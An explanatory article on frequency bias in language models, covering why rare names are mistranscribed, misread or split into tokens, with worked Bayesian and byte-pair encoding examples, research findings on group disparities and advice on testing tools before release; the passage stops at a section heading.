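# Frequency bias in language models: why rare names get worse results, and how to test for it before release

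## What frequency bias is and whose names it affects

Frequency bias is the tendency of a language model to favor, or do better on, strings that were common in its training text. Many of the tools that transcribe speech, clean up records, redact personal details and answer questions now use language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to text. With ordinary words, the bias does little harm and often helps, since the common word is usually the right one when a recording is unclear. But a person with a rare name has it on every call and every form, so an error that is occasional across all users can happen to that person regularly.

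YouTube's automatic captions misspelled some staff names when the American radio show *On the Media* read them out at the end of a December 2025 broadcast. Language Log's *Name-transcription slop* (2025), a post on a linguistics blog, compares the captions with the spellings on the show's website. Molly Rosen and Katya Rogers were transcribed correctly, but Candice Wang became "Candace Wong" and Micah Loewinger became "Michael Owinger". "Micah Loewinger" and "Michael Owinger" sound almost the same, but the captions moved the "L" to the end of the first name, which produced a very common first name and a surname that hardly anyone has.

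That fits frequency bias well, but one list of credits can't establish it. The same captions gave "Broo Gladstone" for Brooke Gladstone and "Jennifer Mnson" for Jennifer Munson. Jennifer Munson is not a rare name, so something other than rarity caused those two errors.

### How a model comes to favor common strings

Language models write by next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, the software picks one, and the process repeats. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, and it may be a whole word or name or a piece of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of *Emily*, which a tokenizer may keep whole, and *Emilee*, which it may cut into "Emi" and "lee". Emily is then a single-token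 name and Emilee a split name for that tokenizer, though another may cut them differently.

Models learn their probabilities mostly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training covers the later stages that turn the pretrained model into an assistant. The trained model has a prior for every string, which is the probability it gives the string before taking account of the evidence in the input. In transcription the evidence is the sound, and in reading a scanned form it is the ink. Clear evidence usually outweighs the prior, but when the evidence is poor, the prior determines the output. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) shows this happening in scans of historical Uruguayan documents. Where the image was ambiguous, a text-reading system called Surya often produced an English word in a Spanish document.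 Another model, Qwen 3.6, silently corrected the misspelling "avejas" (bees, properly "abejas") but left "permamentes" as it stood. Both behaviors could cause problems for an archive that wants names exactly as the clerk wrote them.

The standard demonstration of frequency bias uses a decoding task rather than names. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a simple cipher. Decoding follows the same steps whatever the message is, so the likelihood of the answer should not affect accuracy. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall, but it was still more accurate on probable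 text and used fewer reasoning tokens on it.

Those models are old now, but more recent work suggests that the underlying preference persists. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measured the probability that base models (pretrained models without post-training) gave to grammatical sentences, and the probability fell in every model as the words got rarer. This is direct evidence about the preference, but it doesn't show how often the preference leads to mistakes.

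*Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) tested models on a more practical task, repairing damaged entries in a table of hospital records. With the real hospital names in place, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.88 on the columns that identify each hospital, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many errors a model repaired with how many of its repairs were right. With made-up syllables in place of the names, it scored 0.16. The drop was largely limited to repairing these columns. The model's repairs to the other columns still scored between 0.91 and 0.95, and it scored 0.73 at detecting damage to the made-up identities. The drop should not be attributed entirely to unfamiliar spelling, because a model can fill in a real hospital's missing identifier from memory but cannot do this for an invented hospital.

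### Frequency in text and number of bearers

Name frequency is how often a name occurs in the training text, which can differ greatly from how many people have the name. Very few people are called Beyoncé, but the name is all over the web, so models are trained on it in thousands of contexts. Conversely, millions of people may share a surname that rarely appears in English text, because they and those who write about them mostly use another language or script. Each spelling also has its own frequency, so Emilee benefits little from the popularity of Emily.

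The names a finished assistant favors can also differ from those in population records. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compares the names that models give invented characters with civil registries in four languages. Gemini Flash Lite repeatedly uses the name Elias across languages, while Google's Gemma models favor Tiber, a name few parents anywhere give a child, in only one language.

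Most developers do not publish their training text, so researchers usually have to estimate how often a name appears in it, and their methods are not interchangeable. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted names in public reconstructions of the text behind four early models. Nayeem and Rafiei used counts from Florida's voter register of June 2022, and note that they could not observe how often each name occurred in training. Both papers use the term "frequency", which means occurrences in text in the first and number of registered voters in the second. Readers of a test report need to know which of the two its author used before they can judge a claim about rarity.

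### Accuracy, treatment and association

People often confuse three complaints about names and AI. The first is about accuracy, or whether the tool spells, finds or answers correctly when the input contains a particular name. The second is about treatment, meaning what the tool does for or to the person named. The third is about association, the pleasant or unpleasant ideas that a model links with the name. A tool can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

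Of these complaints, unequal treatment has the longest history. In a well-known 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers comparable résumés under different names. White-associated names drew roughly 50% more callbacks than Black-associated names, a gap that had nothing to do with misspelling. Researchers now run similar tests on language models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, about 300,000 times. The models more often chose names that were popular, older, white-associated and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. So a name's popularity can affect which person a model chooses as well as how a transcript spells the name, which is one reason people confuse the complaints.

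The evidence that rarity itself gives names negative associations is weaker than commonly thought. In their abstract, Wolfe and Caliskan report a correlation of 0.49 in BERT, an early Google model, between how common a minority-associated name was and how closely the model linked it with pleasant words. But their full results depend heavily on the model and word list. With the same list of 25 words, the correlation was about zero in two of the other three models and slightly negative in the third. With a list of eight words, the correlation disappeared in BERT too, but there was a modest one in T5, another Google model.

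Frequency bias in public services is primarily a question of accuracy, which is easier to test than treatment or association because there is a right answer: the caller's name is Loewinger or it isn't. Treatment and association matter to such a test mainly when the rarity of a name affects them, for instance when a screening tool garbles an applicant's name and then scores the garbled version. Accuracy errors are still a serious concern. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of how language researchers use names, argues that failures of recognition harm people's dignity as well as their practical interests, and that the harm falls unequally.

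### From rare names to groups of people

A bias about strings becomes a difference between groups through simple averaging. Suppose a tool gets 2% of common names wrong and 12% of rare ones, and makes no other distinction between people. In group A, 20% of members have rare names; in group B, 60% do. (The numbers are invented.)

- Group A's error rate: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%
- Group B's error rate: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%

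The gap in error rate between the two groups is 4 percentage points, even though nothing in the tool refers to groups. It arises because the tool does worse on rare names and rare names are more common in one group. If either condition were absent, name frequency would not cause a gap.

The second condition often holds, but minority groups' names are not always rarer than white people's names. In the training text that Wolfe and Caliskan examined, white men's names were the most frequent, but Black men's names were more frequent than white women's. Tokenization also varies by group. After Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for a name's length and number of bearers, the odds that at least one of 12 tokenizers kept the name whole were less than half as high for Black- and Hispanic-associated names as for white-associated ones. For Asian- and Pacific Islander-associated names, the odds were about one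 and a half times as high as for white-associated ones.

The first condition can fail as well. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had models infer race or ethnicity from names in Florida and North Carolina records. Gemini 3.0 Flash did as well on surnames absent from the 2010 US Census list as on the others. The task probably explains much of this result, since the form of a surname can hint at its origin even to a reader who has never seen it. The form helps much less when a system hears a name and has to choose between the spellings Loewinger and Lowinger.

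Results can also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to rarity. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested systems that detect names in order to hide them, and most of them missed Asian- and Pacific Islander-associated names especially often, even in a set of names balanced by how common they are in the US population. Length was partly responsible, since nearly all the hardest of these names had two letters, but the systems still did worse on them than on white- and Hispanic-associated names of the same length in almost every case. Given names that are also ordinary English words went undetected 42% of the time, compared with 24% for other names. The study makes a good case that rarity was not the only cause, but it does not rule rarity out, because it balanced names by number of bearers, and they may still have been unequally common in text.

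All such comparisons rely on group-associated names, meaning names borne mostly by members of one group in some population record. The association is statistical and does not reveal any individual's group. In Wolfe and Caliskan's list, more than 80% of names had at least 70% of their bearers in a single racial category, which still leaves many people whose name is associated with a group other than their own. Naming customs can also make names misleading. For example, *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* mentions people in China who use Billboard or Pray as an English name.

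### Where public tools meet names

Voice lines are the most exposed, because callers usually have to give a name before anything else can happen. Some general practices in South Yorkshire now answer the telephone with an automated receptionist, often called Emma, that asks for name, date of birth and address. When it fails to understand, it asks the caller to spell, sometimes in the "alpha, bravo, charlie" alphabet. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) reports that this happens mostly to callers with a broad local accent or a name that is unusual in English. The patients' group collected complaints and interviews but did not measure error rates, so we can't tell from its report how much of the problem is due to accent and how much to name. The report does show a burden that an accuracy figure would miss, since a caller who spells out a surname three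 times may end up with a correct record and count as a success.

Transcription errors are worse when they look plausible. *Who Are We Talking About?* (2022), a study of speech recognition and translation, found that replacing a name with an entirely different one was among the most common errors in the baseline recognizer's transcripts. For example, "Mr Allister" became "Mr Muhammadi". Not every swap is frequency bias, since this one hardly favors the more common English name, but a clerk reading the transcript would have no reason to doubt it. Such errors are easy to miss in overall scores. The usual score, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a 100-word message contains one two-word name and the tool gets both words wrong every time, the name adds only two percentage points. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and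 colleagues, 2026), which compares eleven current dictation systems, counts errors in names separately for this kind of reason.

Typed forms have this problem too. TechSpot reported on a British campaign, "I am not a typo", which found that Microsoft's UK English dictionary flagged or rejected 41% of 13,532 names recently given to children in the UK. Irish, Indian and Welsh names fared especially badly. A spelling dictionary is simpler than a language model, since it either lists a name or doesn't, but the insult to the person filling in the form is much the same. Forms also contain postcodes, case numbers and reference codes, which are the extreme case of rarity. A newly issued reference number may never have appeared in any training text, and a single wrong character can point to somebody else's file.

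Redaction tools remove personal details from documents, but a name that the tool fails to recognize stays in the document. Anthropic's Clio system, which summarizes conversations with Claude so that staff can study how people use it, also depends on a model recognizing names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), a study of privacy failures, describes how Clio relies on an instruction to the model to leave names out.

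A search tool may miss a record if a transcription tool misspelled the name in it, even when the query is spelled correctly. It can also add its own errors by "correcting" a rare surname to a common one. Chat assistants encounter names in users' profiles, in pasted letters and résumés, and in stored memory, where Nayeem and Rafiei note that names are among the items chatbots most often keep. Users also ask chat assistants about people, including some who appear in only a line or two of the training text.

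## How a preference for common strings becomes an error

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lets us work out how clear the sound or the ink has to be before a rare name can beat a model's prior for a common one. Take a rare name R and a similar common name C. Once the tool has the input, the odds of R against C are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

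P(R | input) / P(C | input) = [P(R) / P(C)] × [P(input | R) / P(input | C)]

The prior odds compare how probable the two names are before the caller speaks. The likelihood ratio compares how well each name explains the sound, so a ratio of 50 means that this recording would be 50 times as probable if the caller said R as if the caller said C.

### A worked example

Suppose that C is 500 times likelier than R beforehand. (The numbers are again invented.)

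| Caller's name | Phone line | Evidence favors | Prior favors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Clear | R, 2,000 to 1 | C, 500 to 1 | R wins, 4 to 1 |
| R | Noisy | R, 50 to 1 | C, 500 to 1 | C wins, 10 to 1 |
| C | Noisy | C, 50 to 1 | C, 500 to 1 | C wins, 25,000 to 1 |

On the noisy line, the evidence still favors the first caller's correct name, R, fairly strongly, but the tool gets it wrong because R needs evidence stronger than 500 to 1 to beat C. For the caller named C, the tool would make a mistake only if the noise favored the wrong name by more than 500 to 1. The same noise can therefore make the first caller's record wrong without affecting the other's, and a noise test that used only common names would suggest that the tool handles noise well.

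Transcription software makes this worse because it normally outputs only the most likely string. At odds of 10 to 1 against R, the model still gives R a probability of about 1 in 11, but a caller named R gets the wrong name on every call like this one.

If callers named C really outnumber callers named R by 500 to 1, choosing C produces the fewest mistakes overall, though all of them fall on people named R. But the prior comes from training text, and a clinic's patients are not a random sample of the web. Suppose C is only five times as common as R among the patients. The correct odds on the noisy line are then 50 to 5, or 10 to 1 in favor of R, but the tool still writes C, which produces more errors in total than choosing R would.

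The argument comes from *Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues. They claim that a language model's behavior should look like that of a system that computes a prior and a likelihood as separate quantities, not that the model actually computes them. They also extend the argument to tasks with exactly one right answer, where the prior ought to be irrelevant. A model learns such a task imperfectly, so it gives wrong answers some probability, and the prior then affects which answer is most probable.

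### The cipher experiments

The cipher test examined that extension. Its results are for the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are out of date, but the design is still good. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service. They made a less probable set by swapping some words for unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, and a very improbable set by shuffling the words of the second. They then enciphered all three sets by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and checked that the enciphered texts were about equally improbable. Any difference in accuracy should therefore come from how probable the answer was. The 51% and 13% given earlier are GPT-4's scores on the probable and the shuffled sentences. When asked to reverse the order of the words in a sequence, GPT-4 got 97% right if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

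A shuffled sentence is much stranger than a rare surname, so these gaps are a poor guide to the size of the effect on names. Two of the paper's other experiments are more like the case of a rare name. In one, the researchers changed a single word of a probable sentence by at most two letters, turning "a bridge of their own" into "a bridge of their owl". Both models wrote the expected word more often than the word actually in the message. GPT-4 also changed "otters" to "others" and, in a sentence from the main test, the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". The last error resembles what happened to Micah Loewinger's name in the radio captions.

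In the other experiment, GPT-4 had to join the first letters of several words to spell a seven-letter word. Every answer had the same length and the same number of tokens, which removes two common confounders. Accuracy was 76% for the most probable answers and 67% for the least probable. The difference is real but far smaller, and some of the errors behind it may not be shifts toward a common string. In the paper's example, GPT-4 wrote "GAMENIL" for "GAMELIN", and neither is common.

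The errors were more extreme when GPT-4 had barely learned the task. When the cipher used a rare shift of 10 places, GPT-4 sometimes produced a motivational saying or the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. This fits the formula, because a model that can extract almost no evidence from its input relies almost entirely on the prior. The effect also occurs with numbers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

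The most useful result for anyone testing a tool may be that models have more trouble producing improbable strings than reading them. A shift of 13 places is its own inverse, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and encoded only 21% of them, apparently because encoding requires it to write gibberish instead of English. The probability of the input had weaker and less consistent effects. The prior should therefore harm transcription, where the model must write the name, more than tasks where it only reads the name.

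The exception is any task that depends on information the model could only have learned alongside that particular input. When asked for the birthdays of public figures, GPT-4 got 99% right for the people web text mentions most and 23% for those it mentions least. The model may never have learned the missing birthdays, so the prior is not the main problem there.

### How much remains in newer models

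Reasoning step by step raises accuracy on these tasks, but models still do better when the answer is a more probable string. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode single strings one letter at a time. All the strings had seven letters and two tokens, and they ranged from ordinary words such as "mariner" to non-words such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

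In their follow-up on OpenAI's o1, McCoy and colleagues found that accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller. The penalty for rare versions of a task had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 could form acronyms from second letters as well as from first letters, whereas GPT-4 had done far worse with second letters. The penalty reappeared only when the researchers made the problems harder.

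Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o at the end of 2024. With shifts of 3, 6 and 9 places, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of texts made of real words, against 28%, 40% and 32% of texts made of nonsense words. Each figure comes from only 25 texts, so the differences among the nonsense scores mean little, but the difference between real and nonsense words is too large to be chance. Musawi and Lu blame memorization, since GPT-4o may have seen the enciphered forms of ordinary words in training. That is probably part of the cause, but it explains another of their results less convincingly. When asked to write out the table of letter substitutions first, GPT-4o produced correct tables for both kinds of text. At a shift of 3, it then gave the right answer for 80% of the real-word texts but only 6% of the nonsense ones, counting encoding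 and decoding together.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the cipher test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute uses pictures. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models that take images as input, asking them to count the parts of familiar things, some of which had been altered to have an unusual number. The usual count corresponds to the common name, and the picture corresponds to the evidence. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on altered ones. Smaller open models from Google and Alibaba fell less, to 64.6% and 62.1%.

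The direction of the mistakes makes this good evidence for the Bayesian account. Across the altered images, 77% of the models' errors gave the usual count. If the models were merely bad at counting, their errors should have been more scattered. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of the same kind, found average accuracy of 17% on tasks such as counting the stripes in an altered Adidas logo. Removing the background of the images raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that context can strengthen a prior. Longer reasoning raised accuracy at first, to about 40%, and then lowered it.

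So the tendency is still present in models released in 2026, at least where a strong expectation conflicts with the evidence. This doesn't establish how large it is for names. An expectation that an animal has four legs rests on knowledge about the world as well as on how often people write "four legs", so it may be much stronger than a preference for one surname over another.

### When the evidence is sound or ink

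Studies of reading and transcription are closer to what a public office does, though few of them isolate the effect of the prior. *LinguDistill* (2026) comes closest, because it compares two versions of a small image-reading model, one of which had extra training to restore its command of language. The version with the stronger language prior failed on 11 of 50 strings that were not meaningful words, reading "PEAEC" as "peace", while the other version failed on 4. The version with the stronger prior also did worse on handwriting, which the paper attributes to the prior having more influence when letters are hard to make out. Some of the handwriting examples do not fit that explanation well, because the model misread the common words "beer" and "soul" as "6er" and "saul".

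Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, altered characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic text and compared five open image-reading language models with two traditional text recognizers. All five language models departed further from the text on the page than either traditional system did. Avoiding language models would not rid an archive of errors, however, because a recognizer with a weak prior makes mistakes too. *When Low CER is Not Enough* found that DocTR, a traditional recognizer, preserved the Uruguayan clerks' spelling mistakes but introduced errors by misreading letters.

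Better audio can't help a speech recognizer choose between Carolyn and Karolyn, because the names sound the same. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the choice depends only on the prior. With prior odds of 500 to 1 in favor of Carolyn, the recognizer writes every Karolyn as Carolyn unless it has other information, such as a patient list. *PAC* (2025), which proposes a way of training speech recognizers on pronunciation, points out that ordinary training on recordings and their transcripts doesn't explicitly teach a model to tell such words apart.

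*Listen to the Latents* (2026) looked for signs of this uncertainty inside a small IBM speech model, Granite-4.0-1B-Speech. Just before the model chose a token that belonged to a name, its internal state tended to lie further than usual from the region that the underlying language model uses for ordinary text. The shift was largest at the first token of a name that the tokenizer had split. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model has not yet settled on one of several similar-sounding spellings, such as Carolyn and Karolyn. That is plausible, but measuring internal states does not show how often the model chooses the wrong spelling.

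*How to Recognize New Words* (2026) reports that current systems, including those trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, still have trouble recognizing rare and unseen words. Part of that weakness may lie in the likelihood. A recognizer trained on few or no examples of a name may also have a poor estimate of how the name sounds, so even a clear recording provides weaker evidence than it should.

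### Why rare surnames did not hurt a model that guessed ethnicity

The best counter-evidence comes from *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (October 2026), which studies inferring race from names in voter records. It pools 20,000 voters from Florida and North Carolina and groups them by how common their surnames were in the 2010 US Census. The Census Bureau publishes only surnames with at least 100 bearers, so a surname missing from its list is very rare. The study compares language models with the standard statistical method, which combines the surname list with the racial makeup of the neighborhood.

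| Surname's bearers in the 2010 Census | Voters | Gemini 3.0 Flash correct | Standard method correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 2,288 | 86.5% | 42.9% |
| Under 1,000 | 2,091 | 85.1% | 76.9% |
| 1,000 to 20,000 | 5,305 | 83.9% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 or more | 10,316 | 82.6% | 69.9% |

Gemini's accuracy rises slightly as surnames get rarer, the opposite of what we would expect if rare names simply got worse results. Gemini was also probably not just recalling particular voters, because its accuracy did not fall in a test on invented people who appear in no voter file, created by shuffling first names and surnames within each racial category.

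Two possible confounds weaken this result as evidence against frequency bias, though they don't make it evidence for the bias. Gemini saw each voter's full name and county, and given names improved its accuracy considerably. Without the county, its accuracy in Florida was 82.8% with the full name and 69.7% with the surname alone. A rare surname may therefore have come with a common and informative first name. The shuffled names don't rule this out, since each part of them was a real name. The rows of the table may also contain different mixes of groups, and a row with many distinctive Hispanic surnames would be easier than the others.

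Still, there is good reason to expect models to do well at this task. A long Greek surname may occur rarely or never in the training text, but its ending, "-opoulos", occurs in many surnames, often near Greek first names and places. During pretraining, the model learns to associate the ending with that context, and the association carries over to new surnames with the same ending. Splitting a rare name into pieces can even help, since the pieces have usually occurred many times in the training text. The output is also easy because the model only has to produce one of five category labels, all common words, and never the rare string.

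Research on very small models supports the idea that rarity does less harm when a word's form indicates the right answer. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on only 10 million or 100 million words, which made it possible to count exactly how often each model had seen a word. The models had to prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one. Among those trained on the smaller text, accuracy fell by 32 percentage points from common words to rare ones when the incorrect sentence was wrong in meaning ("the boat is sleeping on the mat"), but by only 13 points when it was wrong in grammatical agreement ("the strategists analyzes"). A final "s" is enough to show that a noun is probably plural, but the spelling of a noun like "boat" doesn't show whether it names something that can sleep.

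We can apply the same reasoning to the tasks a public-facing tool performs, but this gives us only theoretical expectations, which a test has to confirm.

| Task | What the tool must produce | Do spelling patterns supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a name's likely origin | One of a few common labels | Often |
| Mark a name for redaction | A label on the right words | Partly, and the surrounding sentence helps |
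| Copy a typed name | The exact string | They hardly matter, since every letter is in the input |
| Transcribe a spoken name or read a poor scan | The exact string | They narrow the choice, and the prior can decide the rest |
| State a fact about a little-known person | A fact tied to that one name | No |

A model may not generalize even when the task allows it. A cipher applies the same rule to every sentence, yet GPT-4 encoded probable sentences about twice as accurately as improbable ones.

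The ethnicity study also shows a prior overriding weak evidence, in this case a prior toward common labels. Where groups share names, the models tended to choose the largest group. Black Americans' surnames overlap heavily with white Americans', and GPT-4.1 mini correctly identified 91% of white voters in Florida but only 49% of Black voters. GPT-5.4 mini, set to reason at length, labeled 91% of a sample as white, although only a quarter of it was. Its accuracy was 33%, compared with 73% when reasoning was switched off.

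## How names are split into tokens and what the split changes

A tokenizer can store only a limited number of strings, so it keeps the most common names whole and splits the rest into pieces. A rare name can therefore get worse results for two reasons that are easy to confuse: it appears less often in the training data, and it is split into several tokens. Many tests compare names that differ in both respects, so it matters whether splitting does any harm by itself.

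### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding is the most widely used way to build a vocabulary, according to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a study of how models process split words. The procedure starts with single characters as the only tokens. It counts every pair of neighboring tokens in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and adds that token to the vocabulary. It then repeats these steps with the new token in place until the vocabulary reaches a preset size, which was about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2.

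Suppose the text contains only four words: "fly" 90 times, "glee" 70 times, "Emily" 60 times and "Emilee" twice. Suppose also that the vocabulary has room for eight merges. (When two pairs tie, this example merges the one that comes first in the word.)

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + y | 150 | ly |
| 2 | f + ly | 90 | fly |
| 3 | l + e | 72 | le |
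| 4 | le + e | 72 | lee |
| 5 | g + lee | 70 | glee |
| 6 | E + m | 62 | Em |
| 7 | Em + i | 62 | Emi |
| 8 | Emi + ly | 60 | Emily |

Emily is now one token. The ninth merge would have joined "Emi" and "lee", but the vocabulary is full, so Emilee stays in two pieces. To split new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. It can handle any name, even one that never appeared in the training text, because the single characters remain in the vocabulary.

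The tokens in a split name need not mean anything. Emilee is split into "Emi" and "lee", and "lee" is a token because of "glee", not because of the name Lee. Emily is a single token, so the two names have no token in common, although they share their first four letters. The model has to learn from context that they are similar.

Other methods choose which pairs to merge somewhat differently. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, divides a pair's count by the counts of its two parts, which favors pairs whose parts seldom occur apart. An and Rudinger (2023) note in *Nichelle and Nancy* that Nancy is one token in BERT but "N" and "ancy" in GPT-2.

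### Name counts in the training text

Since merging depends on counts, names that are common in text should stay whole. Wolfe and Caliskan checked this for 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. The table gives their results for T5 and its training text, a large web crawl called C4.

| Names associated with | Names in the list | Median count in C4 | Single-token in T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
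| White men | 1,216 | 163,014 | 33% |
| Black men | 32 | 125,743 | 22% |
| Asian men | 263 | 66,661 | 20% |
| White women | 1,621 | 41,710 | 12% |
| Asian women | 156 | 32,257 | 20% |
| Hispanic men | 243 | 30,760 | 12% |
| Black women | 37 | 16,843 | 3% |
| Hispanic women | 189 | 13,149 | 7% |

The typical white man's name occurs about 12 times as often as the typical Hispanic woman's name. Across all the names, the correlation between a name's count and whether it was a single token ranged from 0.63 in T5 to 0.84 in BERT. But Asian women's names were single tokens more often than white women's names, despite a lower median count, perhaps because they are short. An and Rudinger found that the Asian-associated first names in their own list averaged 4.4 letters, compared with about 6.5 for Black-associated ones.

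The figures for Black men and women are based on only 32 and 37 names, so they could change a good deal with a different list. The list also came from mortgage records, and even its least common group has a median count of 13,149, so it mostly lacks the very rare names that cause trouble on a telephone line.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers, layer by layer, to fit the surrounding words. To measure this adjustment for names, Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name Taylor, put every other name in Taylor's place, and compared each name's representations across the sentences. The representations of rare names varied less, so the models adjusted those names less to their context. The correlation between a name's count and the similarity of its representations across sentences was between −0.52 and −0.76, depending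 on the model and layer.

Part of this may come from the method. For a split name, the researchers joined the representations of its pieces end to end. In a model that reads from left to right, such as GPT-2, the "lee" in Emilee follows "Emi" in every sentence. That alone would make a split name look more constant than a whole one.

Wolfe and Caliskan also concluded that models "overfit" rare names, meaning that they rely too heavily on the few contexts in which the names appeared during training. This conclusion depended on a second measurement of how far a name's representation moves from its starting point as it passes through the layers. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code for that measurement. With the bug corrected, the measurement no longer had a demonstrable correlation with name frequency. The paper's published abstract still contains the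 claim, so it is easy to cite by mistake. The erratum does not affect the name counts, the single-token shares or the similarity across sentences, but the cause of that similarity is now an open question.

### Varying token count and group separately

An and Rudinger examined the effects of token count and demographic group separately, holding one constant while varying the other. For BERT, they chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and token count (one, two or three). They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer should not depend on the names.

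They generated nearly five million such questions with tempting wrong answers and recorded, for each name, how often the model chose wrong answers containing a given word. With Nichelle in the question, for example, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. This gave each name a profile of 736 such rates, one per word.

If BERT treated two sets of names alike, a simple classifier would distinguish their profiles correctly only about half the time. For most pairs of sets, it was right nearly every time. It perfectly separated single-token Black women's names from single-token white women's names, so group mattered even when token count was equal. It also separated names of the same group that had different token counts. One exception was single-token Asian names, where it could not separate men's from women's. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model closely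 related to BERT, were similar but weaker.

The finding about group is more secure than the finding about token count. When An and Rudinger compared one-token with three-token names of the same group, they did not hold frequency constant, and their own counts show that single-token names are more common in the training text. Some of the difference they attribute to the split could therefore come from the model having seen single-token names more often. The measure also detects differences in behavior rather than worse performance. Two sets of names could have perfectly separable profiles even if the model made the same number of mistakes on both.

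An and Rudinger also tried to remedy this by copying each training question with other names swapped in, so that every group and token count was equally common. This made the training set 16 times larger. Fine-tuning BERT on this set (training it further for the task) did little to make the profiles less separable. They infer that the differences come mainly from pretraining, and leave open whether swapping names in the pretraining text would work better.

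### Half a million names and 12 tokenizers

Nayeem and Rafiei updated the count of single-token names in September 2026. They ran 497,583 first names through 12 tokenizers, including those of GPT-5, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Fewer than 5% of the names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. The count per tokenizer ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek to 20,020 for Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere.

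Even these figures overstate how many names are single tokens in ordinary text, because they count a name if any of eight versions of it, differing in capitalization and in whether a space comes first, is a single token. When only the form names usually take within a sentence is counted, capitalized and after a space, GPT-5's total falls from 13,575 to 6,769. DeepSeek's falls to zero, which looks more like a result of how the software handled spaces than a real lack of single-token names.

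Nayeem and Rafiei compared groups using 7,469 names, each with at least 100 bearers among Florida voters and a strong association with one group. The table gives the share of each group's names that at least one tokenizer kept as a single token. The last column compares each group's names with white-associated names after adjusting for gender, length and number of bearers.

| Names associated with | Women | Men | Adjusted odds ratio |
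|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 35.1% | 64.8% | 1 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 35.6% | 57.3% | 1.55 |
| Hispanic people | 16.7% | 37.5% | 0.47 |
| Black people | 12.1% | 25.2% | 0.42 |

Across men's and women's names, 47.2% of white-associated names were whole for at least one tokenizer, against 17.6% of Black-associated names. For names with the same gender, length and number of bearers, the odds ratio for Black-associated names compared with white-associated names was 0.42, where odds are the chance that a name is whole divided by the chance that it is not. If a white-associated name has a 47% chance of being whole, a comparable Black-associated name has a chance of about 27%. The difference between men's and women's names was larger, with an odds ratio of 3.36 in favor of men's names.

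The odds ratio of 0.42 is good evidence of an unequal outcome, but we can't tell from it how much of the inequality comes from unequal coverage in text. The adjustment for frequency used the number of people with each name, while byte-pair encoding counts how often strings occur in text. If Black-associated names appear in text less often per bearer, the odds ratio will fall below 1 even though the tokenizer applies the same rule to every string.

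### Matched names inside three models

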